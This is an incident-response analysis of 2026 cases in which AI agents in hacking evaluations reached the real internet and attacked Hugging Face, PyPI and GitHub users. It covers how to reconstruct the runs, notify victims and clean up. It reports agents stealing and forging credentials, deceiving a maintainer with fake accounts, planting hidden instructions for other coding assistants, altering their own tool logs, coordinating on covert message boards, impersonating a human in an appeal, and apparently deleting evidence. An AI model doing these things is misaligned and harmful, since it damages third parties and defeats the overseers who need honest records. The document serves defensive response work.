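To work out who was affected, a tester first needs a reliable list of runs and the network access each one actually had. The intended settings are not enough, since Anthropic's misconfigured tests had network access when it believed they were offline. The tester also needs each run's commands, the responses and the time of each action. Without exact times, an affected organisation will struggle to separate the agent's activity from other activity in its logs.

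The transcripts that METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are probably good enough for a history of the attack, but a company looking for one login among thousands may need more precise times.

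Network logs are a useful second source, particularly if the tester keeps them where the agent cannot change them. But a log of the first connection may not show the final target if the traffic passes through another service. When OpenAI's agents sent traffic through a Modal customer's application, such a log would have shown only Modal. The tester then needs the transcript or the intermediate service's records to identify the target.

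A record of which access token an agent used can also lead the tester to the token's owner, and copies of files left on outside services can show whose data the agent took. OpenAI preserved the files in the outside storage account before removing them, and those files led it to Hugging Face, a link it would have lost by deleting everything immediately.

Hugging Face reconstructed a great deal of the agent's activity from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox. The company's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log in hours, where such work would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model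 (one that anyone can download) on its own machines. Other victims may not have such logs, or the staff and hardware to analyse them.

METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, after searching for agents that had used the main message board. To test how complete the collection was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action in the transcripts that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts were missing small pieces, so METR estimated that it had only a bit over 90% of that activity.

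This is a good test because it compares two separate records. If a message exists on the board but no transcript contains the action that wrote it, the transcripts are incomplete. A tester could do the same with its network logs by picking outside connections at random and looking for the matching commands.

METR also found that agents had altered tool records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. These statements are hard to reconcile as written, though the two organisations may mean different logs or different kinds of alteration. METR's finding is a strong reason for anyone reconstructing an incident to check transcripts against records that the agent could not reach.

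### What "no other cases found" can show

Anthropic's second search is decent evidence that the company has not overlooked a large number of similar incidents. It covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first and found all four known incidents again. By a rough calculation, a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so a very poor search is unlikely. But with so few known incidents to find, a search that catches 80% would still find all four about 41% of the time.

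Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the four incidents as a random sample when they are the ones Anthropic had already found. Incidents that earlier searches missed may well be harder to recognise.

Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts would not rule out missed incidents either. If staff read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, but that would still allow for up to 472,000 transcripts with incidents among 472 million. A better test would be to plant realistic examples of different kinds of incident, without telling the people who design the search what they look like, and count how many the search finds.

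The reported result, "no other cases of similar or worse severity", does not rule out milder cases, such as an unwanted account or an altered public page, which someone may still need to clean up. In the technical report that Willison quotes, AISI says that no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge". A tester that reviews all of its own runs may still not know what happened on someone else's computer.

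A lack of complaints from outside adds little reassurance, since the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

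## Who was told, in what order and how fast?

A company that has not noticed an intruder cannot start repairs until somebody tells it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published most of the dates when they discovered and announced their incidents, but far fewer of the dates when they told the people affected.

The table marks these gaps "no public date". Figures in brackets under "Discovery" give the time since the first activity, and those in columns further right give the time since discovery unless marked otherwise.

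| Incident | First activity | Discovery | Notice to developer or evaluator | Notice to hosts and affected parties | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July (first command on its servers) | 20 July (9 days) | None needed, since OpenAI ran the test | Hugging Face: 20 July (same day). Other services: no public date | Hugging Face: 16 July. OpenAI: 21 July (1 day) |
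| Anthropic A, B and C | April for the earliest | 24 July (85 to 114 days for the earliest) | Irregular: 27 July (3 days) | Three organisations: 27 July (3 days), one still unreached on 30 July. PyPI: no public date, but by 30 July | 30 July (6 days) |
| Anthropic D | January | August (at least 182 days) | No public date | No public date, but by 9 September | 9 September (9 to 39 days) |
| OpenAI at Irregular | No public date | No public date | OpenAI: 29 July | No public date, but by 4 August | 4 August (6 days after OpenAI heard) |
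| AISI | 25 July | 28 July (3 days) | OpenAI: 3 August (6 days). Anthropic: no public date | GitHub and others: no public date, but by 4 August (at most 7 days) | 4 August (7 days) |

The table leaves out Meta's case, whose dates of discovery and notice remain unclear. The September date for incident D comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

In the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, the notice went out between 88 and 117 days after the agent's first activity. Only three of those days came after Anthropic found the problem, so better detection would have helped that victim far more than faster notice. In AISI's case, faster notice may have helped more, because it took three days to detect the activity, then six more to tell OpenAI and up to seven to tell everyone else.

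### The breached companies

Hugging Face had told the public and law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's first message, on 17 July, was only a customer enquiry.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its own responders had found, not yet knowing that its agents were behind the breach. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It would probably have taken OpenAI longer to understand the breach if it had delayed its warning until it had a full explanation.

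Reuters reported a similar order of events in a story that CTech carried as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI alerted the company. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people said the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. This fits OpenAI's account if Wolf and the others did not count the customer enquiry of 17 July.

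Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeated Reuters' finding that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had heard of the breach. Neither outlet reported that the FBI alerted OpenAI, and OpenAI says it discovered the activity through its own security alert. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Reuters' story contained several inaccuracies but would not specify them, and the FBI declined to comment.

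Hugging Face had closed the holes and removed the intruder before OpenAI identified itself, but the notice told Hugging Face who the intruder was and what it had been looking for. A company that has lost data to an unknown attacker has to consider that the attacker may extort it or sell the data. A test agent looking for benchmark answers doesn't raise the same concerns, although this one had left some of the data where strangers could download it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

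In its 16 July post, Hugging Face said it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data, and that it would contact any affected parties directly. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts.

Eleven days later it released a much fuller account, which Fortune (2026) describes as a 23-page report. According to the passage Schneier quotes from it, the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the hacking benchmarks. The only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about search queries. The public accounts do not record when the datasets' owners found out.

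The owners of the leaked tokens that agents had used also had reason to want a direct message. A user can easily ignore general advice to replace tokens, but will probably act if told that an intruder has used theirs.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents first wrote a file to an outside platform on 26 May, when an agent used one of those tokens to change a Hugging Face repository. The report gives no date on which OpenAI told Hugging Face or the token's owner about the change. If Hugging Face first heard of it on 20 July, that was 55 days later.

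### The organisation that Anthropic could not reach

In its July post, Anthropic writes that it notified all three affected organisations on 27 July, but also that it had reached only two and was still trying to contact the third. "Notified" here must therefore mean that Anthropic had sent each organisation a message, not that someone there had read it. In its September assessment, Anthropic says that it has notified the affected parties, which by then included those in incident D.

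A published timeline should give the dates of both the notice and the victim's reply. An unanswered notice leaves the victim with the same weak password and perhaps the same remote-control script on its server.

A victim might not answer because an unexpected email saying that an AI model has broken into the company's database looks a lot like phishing, and a small company may have nobody who reads its security address. The tester can ask the victim's hosting company, which usually has a working billing contact, to pass the message on. A national cyber agency can also help. AISI encourages organisations to sign up for Early Warning, a free service run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that alerts members to possible attacks on their networks. Registration also makes an organisation easier to reach.

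### Notices between developers and evaluators

Two days after Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one. Anthropic's message may well have prompted Irregular to check its other customers' runs, though neither company says so.

The order of Anthropic's notices matters because other developers' agents used the same environment. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on Thursday 23 July but did not tell Irregular until the following Monday. Any of the other developers' agents running that weekend could also have reached the internet. Irregular says it had resolved the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, which leaves open whether the connection was still live over the weekend.

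Anthropic could have told Irregular on the Thursday that the environment was online when it should not have been, even without knowing whom its agents had harmed. Irregular could have acted on that fact alone. For this reason, an evaluator that serves several developers should probably be told first, even before the victims.

When several developers' agents have attacked the same victim, it is harder to decide who should notify it. Anthropic itself wrote to the three organisations affected in its case. In the case at Irregular, OpenAI reports that "affected third parties were notified", but does not say who notified them.

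Irregular writes that all the later disclosures refer to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, and that the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of its incidents had a different scenario. But Irregular's statement makes it more likely that agents from more than one developer attacked the same company, the one whose name resembled a fictional target's.

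If so, that company could have received separate notices from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, each covering only the developer's own agents. Irregular was better placed than any of the three developers to put the runs into one timeline, but according to The Record, it has not said how many incidents there were in total.

AISI told authorities before it told OpenAI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI briefed bodies including the NCSC later on the day of discovery. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) adds GC3, the UK government's cyber coordination centre, and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. It says AISI promptly brought in these bodies, along with GitHub and the model developers. "Promptly" describes the NCSC briefing better than the message to OpenAI, which arrived six days after discovery and one day before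 publication.

AISI had a plausible reason to take longer to tell OpenAI. The alert concerned a Mythos 5 run, and staff reviewed the other runs over the following hours and days. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions also did little known harm. Even so, a provisional warning would have been useful, because a developer can search its own records for the same behaviour and may be able to recognise another lab's agent in the traces. The date Anthropic heard matters more, because its model took nearly all the unsanctioned actions, but that date is not public.

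### Hosts and the owners of misused accounts

AISI told GitHub about the malicious activity before publishing. The two notified GitHub users jointly, and AISI contacted other affected parties itself. AISI does not say in its statement who wrote the messages to GitHub users or when they were sent.

A host can reach people known only by a screen name, and users have more reason to believe a message inside their GitHub account than an email from an institute they may never have heard of. But a host is mainly concerned with its own platform. GitHub can tell users that an account broke its rules, while AISI has to explain what the agent was trying to do and whether it got anything.

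In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly". A service's customers often have more to fix than its owner does. OpenAI's agents entered accounts that belonged to customers, and if OpenAI notified only the services, those customers would have to rely on the services to tell them.

On the storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1, for instance, agents misused an account whose credentials they had found in a public archive of pasted text, and added their own content to a public software repository stored there. The account's owner had more to repair than the platform did, because the owner had to change the credentials and check the stored files. OpenAI describes preserving and removing the agents' material, but it does not say who told the owner.

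Modal's customer similarly had to close an open application before somebody else found it. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the break-in on 28 July, 19 days after OpenAI's agents first ran code there. Bubna did not say who had informed Modal or when the customer heard.

PyPI had already removed the malicious package from incident A before Anthropic contacted it, but the indicators it received could still help its staff check whether the same account or code had appeared elsewhere.

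Fifteen outside systems ran the package, but Anthropic's July post counts only one of their owners, the security company that lost credentials, among the three affected organisations. If the other 14 systems were all scanners, their owners lost little by not hearing early. Still, it would have been safer in July to tell any owners that Anthropic or PyPI could identify.

### Makers of software with newly found flaws

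OpenAI's quickest notice was a vulnerability report, a type of disclosure for which the industry already had a routine. It reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog on 6 July, a day after discovering the takeover and two weeks before it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. By 21 July it had also reported the separate flaw that agents exploited to reach the internet after the repair.

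JFrog told its customers through release notes, the usual channel. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites the notes for a new version of Artifactory, which list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. The notes were public by 28 July, 22 days after OpenAI's first report, which is fast by the usual 90-day standard. Any other organisation running its own copy of Artifactory could then see that it needed to update.

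The clarity of the task probably explains much of the speed. A software maker has a security contact and expects such reports, and the finder can send one without admitting to harming anybody. When OpenAI wrote to JFrog on 6 July, it had a flaw to report but had not yet recognised a wider incident. Its agents had used Hugging Face users' tokens in May, and those users would not have learned anything from the report to JFrog.

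Hugging Face also made flawed software, and by 16 July it had found and closed two of the flaws without OpenAI's help. It could still learn more from the transcripts, because OpenAI's report describes another technique that an agent used to read a fragment of a server's memory. An attacker often leaves clearer traces of the method that worked best than of the others, so a tester should report every flaw its agents exploited, including those that gained them little.

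### Notices to individuals

Sinan Can Demir, the student who exposed the malicious code in myNetwork, learned from AISI that he had been arguing with an AI agent. He told Reuters, in the interview carried by Carrier Management, that the news shocked him. The story does not give the date of AISI's message. AISI's public account on 4 August shortened and redacted the exchange and did not identify him.

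Demir had no password to change, but he needed to know that the two people who had contradicted him in public did not exist. A private message tells Demir this but not an employer who comes across the thread, so AISI could usefully have offered him a statement to link to as well. It helps that GitHub confirmed to Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts.

The two developers needed a more urgent warning because GitHub could not remove the emails and files that the agent had sent them directly. AISI had the agent's record of where it had sent the messages and files, so it could write to the developers and list the senders and files. Reuters could not reach myNetwork's creator, and there is no public account of what either developer was told.

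The reader who commented on Schneier's post noted that one agent had signed off in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer. Someone an agent has just tried to deceive with a message tailored that carefully may reasonably suspect the warning that follows, particularly if it claims to come from a British government institute and concerns a rogue AI. AISI could make its warning easier to check by also sending it through GitHub, or by giving a contact listed on its own website.

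The GitHub user who tested the agent's code in a container needed to know that the agent had briefly gained access, because the user might otherwise have assumed that the code had done nothing. Others, such as the users whose email addresses an agent downloaded in incident B, had no contact with the agent. Anthropic could hardly write to them all without using the stolen data again, so they depend on the company to tell them. Anthropic's notice therefore had to be specific enough for the company to identify them.

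### What a useful notice contains

A victim can act on a notice only if it is specific. The published reports show how much detail a tester can provide, though much of it became public only weeks after the first messages.

| Item | What the recipient can do with it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact times, with time zone | Separate the agent's actions from others in the logs | First command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July |
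| Systems and accounts touched | Decide what to inspect or rebuild | 41 Hugging Face dataset servers |
| Data and credentials taken | Replace the credentials and warn the people concerned | Hugging Face's database credentials and dozens of keys for other companies' services |
| Changes and deletions | Restore records | The user account deleted in Anthropic's incident B |
| Indicators | Search for activity that the tester missed | Those that Anthropic sent to PyPI |
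| Artefacts still live | Remove them, or avoid running them | Files that the AISI agent sent to developers |
| The agent's task | Know where to look first | Finding answers to ExploitGym |
| A contact, and whether the agent has stopped | Check that the notice is real and ask questions | The security address in Hugging Face's public notice |

Most of the list also applies to an ordinary breach. The agent's task is the exception, because victims of ordinary breaches rarely learn what the intruder wanted. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the affected data only as a limited set of internal datasets. Once it knew about the benchmark, it could see why the agents had picked those five customer datasets.

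Hugging Face's first notice covered much of this list. The company outlined the affected systems, said that the intruder had taken credentials, and gave users advice and a contact address. It had already extracted indicators but did not include them in the post, and it said only that the attack took place over a weekend. This was enough for most users, who needed to replace a token rather than search a server. A company whose keys the agents had taken from Hugging Face would have needed more detail, ideally in private.

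Recipients have said much less about the notices testers sent them. Demir has described the main thing AISI told him. Hugging Face and OpenAI agree that their exchange on 20 July was about credentials, and OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's report on the attack. OpenAI does not say whether any credentials besides the two already replaced still worked. Bubna's statement shows what Modal knew by 28 July but not how Modal found out.

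Anthropic has not named the organisations involved in its incidents, and its own statement is the only evidence outsiders have that it is helping those organisations recover. Its private notices may well have been excellent, but outsiders cannot compare them with this list.

### Early notice or firm facts

Testers have good reasons to wait before warning anyone. AISI had to review every run to find everyone its agents had approached. Agents in these incidents also confused real companies with fictional ones, and a tester that rushes could make the same mistake and warn the wrong company. A small firm may spend days on a false alarm and hire an expensive outside investigator.

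These reasons apply much more to some facts than to others. If a tester finds a company's password in an agent's files, the company can replace it within minutes and loses little if the warning was unnecessary. A claim that an agent read customers' personal information has larger consequences, so it is worth taking an extra day to identify the right database. The tester can report the password while it is still checking the database.

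The early notices of 2026 worked fairly well. Hugging Face published before it knew who the attacker was or the full extent of the damage, and added both later. OpenAI's credential warning was even less complete, but it solved the case. Neither notice appears to have led anyone to investigate the wrong problem.

A tester that gives early notice has a duty to follow up. Anthropic did not publicly describe the user account deleted in incident B until September. If its private notice in July also left out the deletion and no update followed, the affected company could have gone 44 days without knowing it had a record to restore. In its first message, the tester should therefore list what it has not yet checked and say when it will write again.

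The tester should usually send the first message on the day it identifies the victim. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and wrote to the victims the following Monday. The delay probably did little damage because so many weeks had already passed, but three days would be a long time for a company whose stolen password still worked, since the whole intrusion at Hugging Face lasted no more than three days.

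It is also easier to put off notifying people when no specific person is responsible for the decision. OpenAI now plans to specify who has the authority to coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate" after a misalignment incident. That should help, but the published plan sets no deadline for the notices.

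## How is what an agent leaves behind found and removed?

After a run is stopped, the agent's accounts, code and files stay on other people's systems until somebody removes them. Agents rarely do this themselves, even when they abandon an attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to its July incident, replayed the attack on myNetwork in a simulation, with 225 runs for each of ten models. In 58% of the runs, the model did not continue the attack, but it typically did not undo its earlier actions against the maintainer.

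### What can remain, and who can remove it

The tester has the best record of what its agent left behind, but other people control most of the places where the artefacts sit.

| Artefact | Example from 2026 | Who can remove it | What removal does not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake account | The invented developers who pressed for the myNetwork change | The host | The effect of messages that people have already read |
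| Proposed code change | The malicious change to myNetwork | The maintainer can close it, and the host can delete it | Anything the code did if a person or an automatic check ran it |
| Hidden instructions to other AI tools | Text in a GitHub issue, aimed at coding assistants | The maintainer or the host | Commands that an assistant has already carried out |
| Published package | The malicious package on PyPI | The registry | Installed copies, and whatever they sent out |
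| Exposed token | A GitHub token in a public note | The issuer, by revoking it | Actions that others have taken with it |
| File sent to a person | The transfers to two developers | The recipient, or the transfer service before anyone downloads it | The effects of opening it |
| Public tunnel or server | The server that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed | The tester or the network provider | Connections that outsiders made while it was open |
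| Data copied elsewhere | Private benchmark rows in a public dataset | The host of the copy | Downloads by other people |
| Access that still works | A remote-control script on a company's server | The owner of the system | What the intruder has read or changed |

When an agent has left a script on a victim's server, it is better for the tester to tell the victim exactly where the script is than to log in with stolen credentials it still holds and delete it. Logging in would be a second intrusion and could overwrite traces that the victim needs.

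Some artefacts are easy to overlook, even for the person who controls the page. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the software security company Socket, that the hidden instructions in the GitHub issue addressed three coding assistants by name. The text was not visible in the normal view of the page. One wary user noticed malicious instructions, but a maintainer checking the page by eye could easily have left some in place.

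A malicious code change may already have run by the time it is rejected. One of OpenAI's agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code that never reached a release, but OpenAI reports that the draft triggered the repository's automatic checks, which ran the agent's code and sent a signal over the network. Even after the draft was closed, someone would still have needed to examine the machine that ran the checks.

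### AISI's clean-up on GitHub and beyond

AISI's agents left most of their artefacts on GitHub. Chaos Labs counts four organisations (shared spaces that can own repositories) and four gists (short public notes) from one Mythos 5 run, in addition to its 145 repositories and 33 software releases. In a different run, the agent attacking myNetwork left fake accounts, comments, the malicious change and the issue with hidden instructions. Willison (2026) describes a figure from AISI's technical report that also shows a fake bot message, written for the next AI agent to read. It claimed that the malicious change had been approved and only needed to be merged.

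AISI could end the runs and isolate the machines on its own, but it needed GitHub for the rest of the cleanup. AISI does not specify which artefacts it removed and which GitHub removed. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts, while Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* reports that GitHub confirmed their removal.

Suspending an account may not be the same as removing it. A host can usually restore a suspended account and may keep its contents for investigators, while deleting an account may also destroy useful records. Organisations can also need to be handled separately if other accounts have access to them. None of these public reports gives both the number of items created and the number removed, which would be the simplest evidence that the clean-up is complete.

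Gooding reports that GitHub suspended the account from the run with the 145 repositories, and that Mythos 5 then appealed the suspension while posing as a human. The agent could only have appealed while a run was active, and AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July. GitHub therefore almost certainly suspended the account on its own initiative, before AISI had explained who was behind it. Gooding does not report how GitHub answered the appeal.

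An appeal like this could undo a removal. It looks to the staff who review it like an ordinary user asking for an account back, and they may restore the account with its repositories if nobody has warned them. A tester can prevent this by giving the host a list of every account its agents opened or took over, including any the host has already suspended.

While processing the agent's repositories, GitHub's Dependabot service, which updates the outside packages a project depends on, ran malicious code in at least 53 containers on GitHub's machines. Chaos Labs points out that these containers exist to run untrusted code in isolation, and AISI found no evidence that the code escaped or compromised GitHub's infrastructure. AISI could not inspect or clean the containers. It could tell GitHub which repositories were involved and when the agent had uploaded the files, but GitHub had to check its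 own records.

The emails and file transfers to the two developers were harder to retrieve. Gooding writes that AISI could not tell whether the recipients had opened the files. The transfer service may have been able to disable the links, but a downloaded file stays on the recipient's computer until the recipient deletes it. Anything the agent left in the wary user's test container likewise stays there until that user deletes it.

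The malicious change went through three versions, and people who copied it needed to know which one they had. The earlier versions could have compromised anyone who ran them after a merge. Chaos Labs reports that the last one depended on an address inside AISI's range and would not have worked elsewhere. AISI could use the transcript to work out which version had been on the GitHub page on a given day. Nobody could reliably do this from the page itself, because the agent had rewritten the visible history.

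Shutting down the test machines removes only some of what an agent leaves behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's public tunnel and the server behind it disappeared when the evaluation ended. But the agent had also registered accounts with outside network providers. Ending a run doesn't close such accounts, and OpenAI does not mention whether the providers closed them.

### The PyPI package and the copied benchmark data

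PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package from Anthropic's incident A within about an hour, although nobody at PyPI knew that an AI test was under way. This is a good result for a registry, but 15 systems had already run the package, and taking a package off a registry doesn't uninstall it from the machines that have it.

Anthropic writes that the agent's code sent the security company's credentials to a collection point that the agent had set up. PyPI did not control that collection point, so the clean-up had to cover at least four things: the package, the PyPI account that published it, the collection point and the credentials. The account mattered because the agent was preparing another package when its session ended. Anthropic's July post does not mention what happened to the account or the collection point.

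Gooding adds that packages are a particular worry because developers' machines, build systems and security scanners automatically download new releases, so an agent that publishes one doesn't have to find each victim. For the same reason, the registry's download records are probably the best place to start looking for victims after the package is gone.

A GPT-5.6 agent copied a few private rows, which OpenAI describes as evaluation data, into a public Hugging Face dataset. Hugging Face can delete the public copy, but datasets on such platforms often keep earlier versions, so deleting the rows from the newest version may leave them in the history. Whoever cleans up has to remove that history too, or close the whole dataset.

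Even complete removal doesn't make the data secret again if somebody has already downloaded it. A leak of a few rows still matters for a benchmark because developers could accidentally train a model on them, and its later score would then partly measure memory. The benchmark's owner needs to know which rows were public and for how long, so that it can replace them.

Agents used one dataset to pass commands to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report calls that dataset "then-public", which implies that somebody has since closed or removed it. The report is less clear about whether the other public copies were also closed or removed, such as the encrypted archive that one agent uploaded in five parts. The 731 MB CyberGym file reached a customer's machine on Modal and, a few hours later, OpenAI's own test environment, so deleting either copy would have left the other.

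### Why stolen credentials have to be revoked

A password or access token is text, and a copy works as well as the original. If an agent stored a stolen token in a file, deleting the file removes one copy, but anyone who has another can still use it. Revoking the token makes every copy useless at once, including those nobody has found, because the service that issued it stops accepting it.

Clean-up may involve many companies even if the agent stored everything in one place. The keys that agents took from Hugging Face, for example, included dozens for other companies' services. Hugging Face could replace some keys itself, but others required action through the service that had issued them.

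Revocation must also cover anything that can produce new credentials. On 13 July, agents took the signing key of Artifactory, OpenAI's package service. The service trusted any access token signed with this key, so anyone who held the key could make new administrator tokens. Cancelling one token would have achieved little, because an agent could have made another.

Six days later, agents running another unreleased model found the encrypted signing key in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the service could read, along with what they needed to decrypt and use it. They then made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI notes that agents that could do this did not need to keep a hidden program running on the service. A search for suspicious programs could therefore have found nothing even though the agents could still get back in.

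OpenAI's timeline includes two other examples of access that can outlast an agent. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens from Artifactory that were valid for a year. On 12 July, they used a stolen key to add a machine on Modal to Hugging Face's private company network. Revoking such a key may not disconnect a machine that has already joined, so Hugging Face needed to check its lists of both keys and connected machines.

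Deleting an exposed token can make matters worse if the owner sees that the public note is gone, assumes the problem is over, and keeps using the same token. In its notice, a tester should describe the deletion and the revocation separately and say which is still outstanding.

### Copies that survive and agents that find them

After an original is deleted, copies may remain in forks (other people's copies of a repository), mirrors (copies of a collection kept on other servers) or caches (copies a service stores to save time). The people who keep these copies often don't know that the original was malicious. AISI's public statement does not mention forks or mirrors of the agents' 145 repositories, so it is unclear whether any existed.

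In OpenAI's case, agents put a dangerous copy in a cache. From 9 July, they tried to get their own software image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) into OpenAI's test machines. They published the image through the outside storage account they were misusing, then got Artifactory to cache it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had fetched or started the false image.

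If OpenAI had cleaned up only the outside account, the false image would still have been in its own cache under a name that its systems trusted. A search for the agents' file names might also have missed it. To find such a copy, a tester has to compare the contents of stored files with the genuine ones, for example by comparing digital fingerprints.

Other agents can also use what an agent leaves behind. The GitHub token that several agents reused in AISI's test was in a public gist. A Mythos 5 agent had put it there so that its malicious code could communicate through GitHub. Agents that found the token took over the account and turned a shared repository into a message board. AISI had isolated the runs from one another on its own machines, but agents in different runs could still interact on GitHub.

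The message board on Artifactory also started small, with a 12 May note asking other agents to upload a missing file. OpenAI later found that agents often left notes in shared systems as a form of memory or to test how a system worked, and that agents who found these notes sometimes inferred that other agents were present.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a group of agents received tasks that half of them could not finish. One line in their configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade messages. That line was enough for agents to start coordinating on the board, and the difference from a comparison set-up was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). An abandoned channel therefore seems worth removing even if every message on it looks harmless.

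Telling later agents to leave old artefacts alone would be a weaker safeguard than revoking a token, which doesn't depend on the agent's obedience. In one of their simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work, to which they had added an explicit instruction not to attack and 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model continued the attack in three of 25 runs. The study acknowledges that an instruction in the original prompt might work better.

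Removing files does not undo anything a model has learned from them. The agents that built a second message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was available. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. The company eventually locked down the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and stopped training that model and its derivatives.

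### When removal destroys evidence

OpenAI unintentionally cleared the first message board when it rebuilt Artifactory after the outage in early July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand the board's significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents built a new board the next day.

The original board, which *AI Safety* describes as erased, was erased only from the live service. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders preserved the old service's storage on 5 July, before the rebuild. OpenAI could later trace the first file that agents wrote there to 20 April, which would have been much harder without saved records. The rebuild therefore does not seem to have destroyed the main evidence, but it did remove the board from view when responders most needed to notice it.

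Saved evidence helps only if someone examines it before deciding the incident is over. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) makes a similar point about the July response, in which testing resumed before responders had connected the shared messages with the repeated attempts to get past the boundary. A few hours reading the saved board could have shown them that they were dealing with a group of agents, but they would first have needed to know the board existed.

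The public also knows far more about the second board than the first. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the count of agents covers 8 to 13 July, after the rebuild, so it can't show how many agents used the board in May and June.

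On 20 July, OpenAI handled the second board more carefully. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, which stopped the conversation and probably left the contents available to investigators. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Testers need to record such accounts before deleting them, because the names and creation times can help others recognise the same activity elsewhere.

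Agents may also destroy evidence. The agent that attacked myNetwork edited its earlier posts after Demir challenged it. On OpenAI's own cluster, containers and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show who deleted them, but the timing suggests an agent did.

Public pages can serve as evidence for people outside the investigation. SC Media notes that Reuters identified Demir and the project, neither of which AISI's first disclosure had named. If hosts and testers erase every trace of such an exchange, reporters have only the tester's redacted version and the memories of those involved. Demir also benefits from a surviving copy, because it shows that he was right. A host could keep the thread, remove the malicious code and add a note identifying the agent's accounts.

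Preserving everything has its own risks, because a tester's evidence folder may contain working passwords and other people's private data, giving somebody another copy to steal. The tester should limit who can open the folder and agree with the data's owner on when to destroy it. A malicious package doesn't need to stay online as evidence, since the host can save a copy and close the public page within minutes.

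### A clean-up sequence

NIST, the US standards agency, has a general model for responding to computer incidents and plans separate recommendations for AI malfunctions. The sequence below is pieced together from the 2026 cases and is not an official procedure. It applies to each artefact separately, so a tester can revoke one token while still looking for others.

1. Preserve the artefacts, transcripts, network logs and affected machines before changing anything. This includes any keys that agents used to encrypt stolen files. Without them, an owner who finds five encrypted parts in a public dataset may be unable to tell what they contain.

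2. Inventory what the agents created, changed and copied. A list organised only by run will miss things, because several agents may use one account, so the tester also needs to go through each account, credential and machine with the host's records. It should work from the agents' actual commands where possible. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the automatic summary of the myNetwork attack used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and parts of the environment. Somebody searching the summary for victims could have dismissed them as fictional.

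3. Revoke credentials as soon as they turn up, without waiting for the inventory to be complete. Long-lived tokens, signing keys and machines that have joined a private network belong on this list too. If the tester can't revoke a credential itself, it has to contact the owner or the issuer immediately.

4. Remove whatever can still do damage first, such as published packages, hidden instructions and open servers. Empty repositories and unused accounts can wait a little longer. Each host removes what is on its own platform, and the owner of a compromised system decides whether to repair it or rebuild it from scratch.

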